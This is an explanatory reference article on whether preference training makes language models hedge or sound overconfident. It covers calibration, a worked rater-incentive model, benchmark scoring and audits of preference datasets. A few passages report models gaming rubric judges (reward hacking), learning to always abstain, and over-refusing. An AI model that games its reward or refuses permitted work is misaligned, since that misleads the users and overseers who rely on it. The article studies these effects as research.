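# Whether preference training rewards hedging or overconfidence in language models

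## What hedging, confidence and preference training mean

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Preference training is part of this later stage. Raters, who may be paid workers or volunteers, compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the best, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some versions replace the raters with an AI judge, a general language model prompted to score answers.

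Choosing between two answers means judging each as a whole, including how sure it sounds. Researchers and developers disagree about whether training on these choices makes a model hedge more or become overconfident.

### Two opposed claims

The overconfidence claim is that preference training makes models sound surer than they should, because raters prefer answers that settle the question over answers that admit doubt. DeVilling (2025) makes a strong version of this claim in *The Polite Liar*. In one example, a model with no access to shipping records is asked when a package will arrive and answers that it should come within three to five business days. DeVilling argues that training encourages such answers because the reward tracks whether raters are satisfied, so a fluent invention can score higher than an honest "I don't know". The essay presents no new rater data, and DeVilling calls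 it a conceptual paper with illustrative examples. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, also lists training for helpfulness among the causes of overconfident answers. Analyses of preference data have also found that raters mark down phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

The hedging claim is that preference training teaches models to qualify everything, so that they answer simple questions with long caveats and clear cases with a list of possibilities. A qualified answer is hard to fault, and a developer may tell raters to reward modesty, as OpenAI suspected had happened with its InstructGPT models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Some designers now guard against the problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models that caption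 images, multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each uncertain phrase beyond a free allowance, so five excess hedges cut the reward to about 61% of its original value. This is a precaution in case a model could game the judge by hedging systematically, and it doesn't show how often models do so. A harsher version of the claim includes refusals, which *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) attributes to policy constraints that the reward signal has absorbed.

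Preference training may reward both hedging and overconfidence. A model could state a wrong date without qualification, then answer a question about diet with excessive warnings. Whether we call the model overconfident, hedging or both depends on which behaviors we count.

### Kinds of hedging

Hedging, as used here, is any wording that reduces commitment to an answer. Suppose a user asks whether a healthy 70-year-old should start taking aspirin every day to prevent a first heart attack. A plain statement would be "No. The risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit." It carries no sign of how sure the speaker is, and readers tend to take it as confident. The same question can also draw these answers:

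| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Weakener | "Probably not, though I'm not sure. I think the risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit." |
| Vagueness | "Aspirin affects the heart and the blood in several ways, and people respond to it differently." |
| Neutrality on a contested value | "It lowers one risk and raises another. Which of them matters more is for you to decide." |
| Cautionary disclaimer | "No. The risk of bleeding outweighs the benefit. This is not medical advice; please ask your doctor." |
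| Refusal | "I can't help with medical questions." |

The medical claim is as firm with the disclaimer as it is in the plain statement. The vague answer expresses no doubt, but almost nothing could prove it wrong. People who complain about hedging often mean refusals too, although a refusal isn't strictly hedging because it gives no answer to soften.

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) divides epistemic markers, the phrases that show how sure a speaker is, into weakeners and strengtheners. Some weakeners, such as "somewhat", soften the content of a claim, while others, such as "I think", lower the speaker's commitment to it. Strengtheners include words that assert certainty, such as "undoubtedly", and verbs like "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. Phrases that point to a source, such as "according to Wikipedia", can weaken or strengthen a claim.

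None of these words has a fixed strength. In the experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge for reasons unrelated to the odds, such as to be polite to a superior or to limit the blame if they turn out to be wrong. A model trained on human text can therefore learn to hedge without being uncertain, and *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) argues that existing work does not separate performed hesitancy from genuine hesitancy.

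Studies often combine several kinds of hedging into one measure, or detect one kind and miss the rest. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words from a list ("might", "perhaps", "probably", "seem"), which would flag only the weakener in the table above. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has an AI judge mark an answer as hedged if it includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, and rates refusal separately. The scoring prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025) gives full marks for decisiveness to an answer that "punts the question", so a model that declined every question would score as perfectly decisive.

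Plain statements are just as hard to classify. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models and coded the wording of each answer as hedged, qualified or assertive. They coded plain statements as qualified by default, along with answers containing "likely" or "generally", and reserved "assertive" for answers with a word like "definitely". Of the wrong answers, 73.2% were qualified and only 2.1% were assertive. These figures show widespread overconfidence if a plain statement counts as confident, but almost none if confidence requires a word like "definitely". The coding was also hard to apply. On a first pass, the two raters reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.498, and they reached 1.0 only after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

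### Three places to look for confidence

Confidence can be measured inside the model, in a number that the model reports, or in the wording of an ordinary answer.

Token-probability confidence is internal to the model, and the user never sees it. In a multiple-choice test, it is the probability the model assigns to the option it selects. For longer answers, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, average the log-probabilities of the tokens and convert the average back into a probability, so that length alone does not make an answer look doubtful. Verbalized confidence is the rating a model generates on request, such as "80%" or "medium confidence". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) already treated it as separate from token probabilities.

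Models express confidence to users in words, which have to be converted to numbers before they can be compared with accuracy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to do this: use values that people have assigned to each phrase, learn the mapping from a small set of examples, or have an AI judge read the phrase in context. The same study points out that expressed confidence may reflect a learned style of communication, a weakness that affects all three methods.

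DeVilling uses a thought experiment to show how much a model's numerical confidence can differ from the confidence its wording conveys. A model reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, so its reported confidence matches its accuracy. But if every answer reads "The answer is X", a user who sees only the text can't tell that three in ten are wrong.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between the stated and internal confidence of 30 models. Across individual questions in eight classification tasks, the average correlation between the two was 0.135. When the paper averaged over questions and compared whole settings, the correlation was 0.26 for base models (those with only the initial text training) and about zero for instruction-tuned models. Both of the tuned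 models' scores tended to cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate, so the result does not mean that these models contradicted themselves.

There is no settled best measure of confidence. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models and found that wording tracked correctness better than stated numbers or token probabilities did. But their prompt asked for the uncertainty, whereas Sadi and colleagues coded hedges that models added unprompted. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal looks better can depend on how the signals are compared, even when the answers stay the same. So a finding that training damages token probabilities is, by itself, little evidence of whether users read more or fewer caveats.

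### Calibration and its usual measure

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Overconfidence is confidence above that rate. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

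ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first 60 right, so its accuracy is 75%, 15 points below its confidence. It gets 26 of the other 40 right, so its accuracy is 65%, 5 points above its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each group: 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

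The model in this example is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. Its average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 71%, so its net overconfidence is 7 points. Its ECE of 11 doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A rise in ECE after training could come from either, so a study has to report the direction before it can support a claim about one or the other.

ECE also doesn't measure whether confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure that with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on users' own devices and found that its stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions, with an ECE of 70.1 points and an AUROC of 0.471. When a model's stated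 confidence is about 99% on nearly every answer, its ECE is roughly 99 minus its accuracy, so the study treats the AUROC as the more substantive result. It also limits the ECE finding to verbalized confidence, because the device does not expose token probabilities.

### From a choice to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues describe the standard procedure for preference training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking gives pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, with six pairs from four answers and 36 from nine.

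Next comes the reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Training fits these numbers to the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, raters should be equally likely to pick either answer, and if A's reward is higher by 1, they should pick A about 73% of the time. The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so a rater who picks an answer because it is right and a rater who picks it because it sounds right produce the same data. In this project the raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons OpenAI collected only one rater's opinion.

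In the last step the language model, now called the policy, generates answers, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. A penalty holds it near its starting point. For each answer y the policy in effect maximizes

r(y) − β log [ π(y) / π_start(y) ]

where π(y) is the probability that the policy now gives the answer, π_start(y) is the probability it gave before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, still presents RLHF as these same parts: preferences, a learned reward, and a policy that may not drift too far.

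A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model at this stage. Suppose raters choose the unhedged version of an answer 60% of the time. By the formula, its reward is about 0.41 higher. At the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the odds of the unhedged version are multiplied by e^(0.41/β). With β = 1, that factor is about 1.5, and a model that used to hedge 90% of the time still hedges about 86% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 58, and the same model hedges only about 13% of the time. Real training may not reach the optimum, but the same calculation applies if raters slightly prefer hedged answers.

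Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs, which still carry the raters' preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this type, replaces r_A in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log [π(A) / π_start(A)], does the same for B, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

### What else sets a model's tone

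Raters' choices are only one influence on how a 2026 model sounds. The model first trains on supervised examples, and if the people who write them write cautiously, it learns caution before anyone compares two answers. The instructions given to raters also matter. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines.

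In mathematics and programming, developers use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where a program compares the final result with an answer key or runs the code. This reward does not depend on tone, but under simple right-or-wrong scoring, admitting ignorance scores no higher than a wrong answer. For questions without an answer key, developers increasingly use written rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that a rubric cover accuracy, completeness, style and safety, with negative items for common pitfalls. An AI judge checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. A safety item that requires advice to see a doctor would directly reward a disclaimer, whatever raters think of disclaimers.

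Rubrics can favour unearned confidence too. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests machine-written rubrics on questions that the evidence cannot answer. In one case, an answer that asserted a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on medical and scientific questions. Even when training used a strong judge, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness, while factual correctness and conciseness declined.

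After all this training, a company can place standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. Sadi and colleagues told their models to answer "accurately and concisely", and asking for concision may well remove some caveats on its own.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions from three model families and found that tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. But "instruction-tuned" may cover supervised examples, preference training and other methods, so the comparison may not show which of them raised confidence. To attribute a change in tone to raters' choices, a study has to compare the same model just before and just after it learns from those choices, using the same system prompt.

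## What a rater's incentives predict

Raters can push a model towards hedging or away from it, depending on how often they catch mistakes and how much caveats annoy them. A small calculation, called the rater model below, shows when they do each. It is an illustration written for this reference, and its numbers are invented.

### A rater who may miss the mistake

Suppose a language model has an answer that is right with probability p. It can state the answer plainly or add a weakener such as "I'm not sure, but". The rater notices a wrong answer with probability d. The weakener costs h points of rating, because it makes the answer less satisfying to read. When the rater does notice an error, the weakener saves s points, because a mistake is easier to forgive if the answer admitted doubt. The average saving is (1 − p) · d · s, so hedging pays when

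(1 − p) · d · s > h

Suppose two raters dislike caveats equally and differ only in how many errors they catch, with p = 0.6, s = 1 and h = 0.1 for both. The hedged answer then scores higher on average when d exceeds 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. A hurried rater catches one error in ten (d = 0.1), so hedging reduces the average penalty for errors by only 0.04. That is less than the 0.1 penalty for the hedge, and the plain answer scores higher. A careful rater catches half the errors (d = 0.5), so the reduction is 0.2 and the hedged answer scores higher.

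The same inequality gives the confidence below which hedging pays, p < 1 − h / (d · s):

| Share of errors the rater notices | Hedging pays if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | never pays |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% |

Instructions to raters can change the sign of h. If the guidelines treat humility as a merit, a weakener might add 0.05 points, which makes h = −0.05. The left side of the inequality can't fall below zero, so hedging raises the expected score even for an answer that is 99% likely to be right, and even with a rater who checks nothing. That would produce the "long hedging answers to simple questions" that Ouyang and colleagues list among InstructGPT's remaining faults. Instructions can also change s. Guidelines that put truthfulness first should increase the penalty for a noticed error, which makes hedging more valuable.

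Raters also mark some right answers as wrong. If they do so with probability f, the weakener reduces the expected penalty by a further p · f · s. For the hurried rater above, f = 0.15 adds 0.09 to the earlier reduction of 0.04, and hedging then gets the better expected rating. On subjects where many raters hold a mistaken belief, a model could learn to hedge correct answers.

The calculation so far treats each answer separately, but a reward model can't reward hedging on doubtful answers alone unless it can recognize them. Suppose half the questions are easy (p = 0.95), half are hard (p = 0.25), and careful raters catch half the errors. A weakener gains 0.275 points on the hard questions and loses 0.075 on the easy ones. A reward model that can't tell them apart learns the average, a gain of 0.1, and training adds weakeners to both. With hurried raters, the average is a loss of 0.06, and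 training removes weakeners from both. Careful raters could therefore produce a model that hedges even on questions it answers correctly 95% of the time.

### Vague answers are harder to catch

A weakener reduces the penalty for an error the rater has noticed, while vagueness lowers d, the chance that the rater notices one, because a vague answer makes fewer claims that the rater can disprove.

Suppose a noticed error lowers the rating by 1 point, and vague wording cuts the chance that the rater notices an error from 0.5 to 0.1. With p = 0.6, vagueness reduces the expected penalty by 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.16 points. If vague wording itself lowers the rating by 0.1, as the weakener does, its net gain is 0.06, less than the weakener's 0.1. But a broad answer can look thorough. If vagueness lowers the rating by only 0.02, its net gain is 0.14, more than the weakener's. Adding a weakener to the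 vague answer would then reduce the expected penalty by just 0.04 while lowering the rating by 0.1, so the best-rated answer is vague and confidently worded.

Vagueness helps little with the hurried rater, who misses most errors anyway, so it can save at most 0.04. In the rater model, then, vagueness helps most with raters who check specific claims but don't mind an answer that has few of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar possible explanation for why reward models favor vague answers. Vague statements are less falsifiable, so raters may penalize them less.

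### How training enlarges a small taste

None of these gains and losses is large, and a rater might barely notice them. But training can magnify a small gap in reward, as in the earlier example of raters who chose the unhedged answer 60% of the time. The size of the effect follows from the optimum of the penalized objective, where the probability of each answer y is

π(y) = π_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

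where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this expression for a hedged answer by the same expression for a plain one removes Z:

odds of hedging after = odds of hedging before × e^((r_hedged − r_plain)/β)

If plain answers win 55% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the reward gap at ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of hedging fall by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. A model that hedged 20% of the time, at odds of 0.25, ends with odds of about 0.034 and hedges about 3% of the time. Other values give these rates for a model that starts at 20%:

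| Plain answers win | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of comparisons | 19% | 14% | 10% |
| 55% | 17% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 14% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

If hedged answers win 55% of comparisons instead, training the same model at β = 0.1 raises its rate of hedging from 20% to 65%. The same formula applies to the two raters from the first example if one point of rating counts as one unit of reward. The hurried rater's 0.06-point preference for the plain answer lowers hedging from 20% to 12%, while the careful rater's 0.1-point preference for the hedge raises it from 20% to 40%.

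These figures assume that the reward model learns the gap exactly and that training reaches the optimum, and neither is likely. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the remaining group. With errors that frequent, a reward model could easily underestimate or overestimate a difference of a few points between hedged and plain answers. The formula also leaves out the ordinary text that OpenAI's main InstructGPT models trained on during this stage, which works against maximizing the reward.

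Some evidence suggests that reward models exaggerate the preferences in their training data. In a sample of the preference data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, close to the 55% used above. On a separate set of rewritten answers, reward models trained on the full dataset favored jargon far more often than people did. If the same happened with weakeners, the true effect would be larger than the table shows. But this evidence is about jargon rather than hedging, and the rewritten answers were different from those in the preference data.

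Training that stops early instead leaves the model closer to where it began. The calculation also assumes that the hedged and plain answers are otherwise equal and that the gap is the same on every question. In practice, hedged answers tend to be longer, and raters may be reacting to the length.

Training can also push a model to the opposite extreme. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines reinforcement learning that penalizes errors and lets the model decline to answer. Under this setup, the model can learn to always decline.

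### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, offers an explanation for overconfidence that doesn't involve raters. It concerns benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A test-taker asked for a stranger's birthday can name a random date and be right about once in 365 tries, so guessing has a slightly higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The paper proves that under right-or-wrong grading, declining to answer is never the best policy, whatever the test-taker believes.

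A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still scores zero, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points from answering. Multiplying by (1 − t) reduces this to p − t, so answering beats abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds t. A penalty of 1 point makes the threshold 50%, 3 points makes it 75%, and 9 points makes it 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the question, as some school examinations do.

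"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge score answers from 1 to 10, and the paper notes that the benchmark's rubric may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four leading models answered each question twice, and a checking step replaced the answer with an abstention whenever the two attempts disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, although with a 1-point penalty for errors its score would have risen from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who ranks models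 by accuracy would therefore reject the more honest system. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the checking step improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the models had to guess, and the step chose the better of the two attempts.

The experiment shows which system scores higher on a scoreboard, but not that scoreboards make models overconfident, because the researchers trained no models. To argue that scoreboards affect training, they rely on the observation that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by these scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the related objection that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of made-up answers, missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them empirically. The argument is also stronger for multiple-choice questions than for open ones.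 *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess on a multiple-choice question always has a positive expected score, whereas a guess on an open question has one only if the model has some idea of the answer.

### From answer keys to raters

An answer key catches every error but charges no more for an error than for "I don't know". Raters may well charge more for an error they notice, but they miss many. The rater model can put the two together. Suppose a rater gives 1 point to any answer that looks right and 0 to "I don't know", and takes off t/(1 − t) for an error they notice. An unnoticed error earns the full point. Answering then pays when

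p > 1 − (1 − t)/d

When a rater means to set the bar at 75%, the real bar is 75% only if they catch every error. It falls to 50% if they catch half the errors, and to zero if they catch a quarter, so that a guess always beats "I don't know". A rater who sincerely wants the model to admit ignorance can therefore reward guessing just as right-or-wrong grading does. This extension is again an illustration and not part of the paper.

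The argument applies less well to wording. Kalai and colleagues analyze the choice between answering and abstaining. A grader that checks only for the right year gives "1912" and "probably 1912" the same mark, so such a benchmark neither rewards nor penalizes the word "probably". Raters read the whole answer and can like or dislike the word itself. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other ways to signal uncertainty, such as hedging, leaving out details and asking questions, but limit their analysis to the "top-level decision of what is said". They treat at least one verbal habit as an easier problem, saying that a single dedicated test could stop a model from opening its answers with "Certainly" because dropping the word barely affects other scores.

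Answer keys and raters may even have opposite effects on how vague a model's answers are. Kalai and colleagues describe a typical bluff as specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". A test that asks for a date gives the vaguer answer no credit, so it encourages precise guesses. A rater who can check the date but not the season might prefer the vague answer.

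*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the case to RLHF, arguing that reward models inherit raters' preference for confident, fluent answers and so score a plausible fabrication higher than an admission of ignorance. In the rater model, this holds when d is low but not when raters check for errors and penalize them. The paper cites earlier work as evidence of the preference but does not test how it changes when raters check answers more carefully. By contrast, Kalai and colleagues count RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, and attribute the remaining ones to benchmarks.

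### Do models respond to stated incentives?

If models already weighed their chance of being right against the penalty for an error, stating that penalty in the prompt would be enough to change their behavior. The four models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all of them still scored worse than a model that never answered.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on 12 versions of small open models from different stages of training. The prompt stated the scoring rule, and in one condition it also contained a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.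 Moon then told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it. Even then, they averaged 0.037 on a measure where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0.

Larger models do not clearly do better. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models as "penalty-blind" when the penalty is stated in the prompt, although building penalties into the training reward did change their behavior. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed level as the penalty rose, and that they kept answering hard questions at a net loss. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained more often when its confidence was low and adjusted its abstentions to the threshold in its instructions.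 Without an instructed threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Moon reads the same study as showing partial compliance at best, since GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if its confidence was above 10%.

These results are stronger evidence against the proposed remedy than against the proposed cause. The experiments changed the rule in a prompt after training, and a model might ignore a stated penalty precisely because training had taught it to guess. The results do show that it is unsafe to assume a language model works out the rater's formula for itself. The rater model assumes only that training reinforces whatever raters scored highly, whether or not the language model represents the odds.

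### Predictions that evidence could overturn

The rater model gives a direction for each of the main conditions:

| Condition | Expected result of preference training |
|---|---|
| Errors are easy to check, and raters have time to check | More weakeners on doubtful answers, and plain statements on safe ones |
| Errors are hard to check, or raters hurry | Plain statements throughout, including on wrong answers |
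| Raters check specific claims but accept broad ones | Vague answers with few weakeners |
| Instructions reward humility or caution | Hedging throughout, including on near-certain answers |
| Instructions reward directness | Fewer weakeners, unless raters catch many errors |

The first condition also requires the reward model to tell doubtful answers from safe ones. If it can't, weakeners should spread to both.

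The type of question changes p, d and h together. Overconfidence should be worst on obscure facts, because models often get them wrong and raters are slow to check them. Kalai and colleagues argue that after a model's initial text training, its error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in its data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A rater would have to look up each birthday to check it. Arithmetic and questions about a text supplied in the prompt are easier to check, so raters should punish confident errors there. In long answers a rater may check only a few of many claims, which lowers d for the rest and favors confident detail.

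Models are likely to add cautionary disclaimers to health and legal answers even when the answer itself is firm, because safety guidelines can lead raters to reward a disclaimer however unlikely an error is. On contested values, such as whether a country should allow assisted dying, a rater who disagrees with an answer can mark it down as if it contained a factual error, even though there may be none. If half the raters dislike a firm answer and each gives it one point less than a neutral answer, neutrality avoids an average loss of 0.5 points, which outweighs a 0.1-point penalty for being neutral.

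Experiments could vary these quantities one at a time. Researchers could show the same pairs of answers to raters with and without an answer key. The key should raise the ratings of hedged wrong answers relative to plain wrong ones, and barely change the ratings of right answers. If raters with the key still preferred the plain wrong answer, s would be smaller than h. More checking could then never make raters favor hedging, and the explanation would fail. Researchers could test h by changing only the instructions. A rule in favor of humility should increase hedging about equally on easy and hard questions, whereas better checking should increase it mainly on hard ones.

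The amplification calculation also implies that if developers train the same model on the same preferences with several values of β, a weaker penalty should move the model's hedging rate further from its starting point, in whichever direction the raters lean. If raters lean different ways on different topics, a single model should learn both habits, for example adding caveats to answers about health but not to answers about obscure dates. The topic of a question should then predict hedging better than the model's chance of answering wrongly does.

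## What existing preference data reward

Developers train reward models on several public datasets that record which of two answers a rater picked. Researchers can therefore check, before any model learns from the data, whether raters tended to pick or reject hedged answers. One audit searched the answers for a list of phrases, and a later one used a method that finds differences between answers without a list.

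### Counting weakeners and strengtheners

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four datasets behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Two came from OpenAI (comparisons of WebGPT answers and of summaries), one was Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" dialogues, and the fourth was a set called Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. The researchers had already compiled 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners from language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They then measured how often each kind of marker appeared in the texts that won and in those that lost:

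| Marker | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Strengtheners and weakeners were both slightly more common in rejected texts, although Zhou and colleagues had expected raters to favor strengtheners. In paired comparisons, raters chose texts with a weakener 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with a strengthener. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with a strengthener.

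The paper concludes that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favor of certainty. But weakeners and strengtheners lost to plain text by about the same margin, so raters may simply have preferred answers without markers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two styles that lose equally often to a third should be evenly matched, yet weakeners still lost to strengtheners. The three comparisons may draw on different kinds of pairs. If so, the 9% is not a fixed penalty for a weakener. Either way, data that favor plain statements discourage expressing uncertainty.

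The gaps are small, but training could still enlarge them. If "9% less often" means that hedged text wins 91 times for every 100 losses, plain text wins about 52% of these comparisons. If it means nine percentage points, plain text wins 54.5%. By the earlier formula, training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 would reduce a model's hedging rate from 20% to about 9% in the first case and 4% in the second.

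A phrase list also misses context. A "maybe" in a summary could report the original writer's doubts, and "I'm not sure" in a dialogue about a dangerous request could be part of a refusal. Zhou and colleagues warn that their patterns may need adapting for other kinds of text. They also pooled the four datasets, so the overall rates could hide opposite preferences in two of them. The synthetic set, as its name suggests, may not record human choices.

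### Finding features without a word list

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analyzed seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the content of a text, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few features at a time. Here it learns 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
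3. Have GPT-5 read five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe the difference in words. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the two don't match better than chance.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the rater's choice from the feature and the difference in length.

The regression is

P(A chosen) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

where z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps a taste for longer or shorter answers from passing as a taste for or against hedging. The paper reports each result as a change in win rate, the gap in the predicted chance of winning between answers with more of the feature and answers with less, at equal length. If the order of the two answers makes no difference, a change of −14 points means that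 the answer with the feature wins about 43% of the time.

The datasets come from very different settings. HH-RLHF is the same Anthropic collection that Zhou and colleagues used. In PRISM, people held conversations about values and contentious topics and ranked answers from several models. In Community Alignment, raters received the same instruction but chose among four answers from a single model. The Reddit data compare comments by their votes, Chatbot Arena collects choices from users of a public site, and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety. These are the features closest to hedging:

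| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
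| Chatbot Arena | Is cautious and noncommittal, with disclaimers or hypotheticals | −21 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative instead of assertive language | +3 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) |

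### Doubt that replaces an answer

The HH-RLHF result is weaker evidence that raters punish uncertainty than it looks, because the feature combines uncertainty with deflection. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the closest match was a feature for answers that express confusion or lack of knowledge and provide nothing of substance. Raters could dislike such answers without objecting to one like "Probably Paris, but I'm not certain."

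PKU-SafeRLHF partly separates them. Definitive answers gained 9 points over answers that hedged or refused, but tentative language on its own was associated with a slight gain. In Community Alignment, answers that depended on the user's circumstances did about as well as firm recommendations. One rater preferred an answer that gave one language level for most jobs and a higher one for senior or research posts, and called another answer "too strict". The preferred answer was conditional because the required level varies by job, and it expressed no doubt about those requirements.

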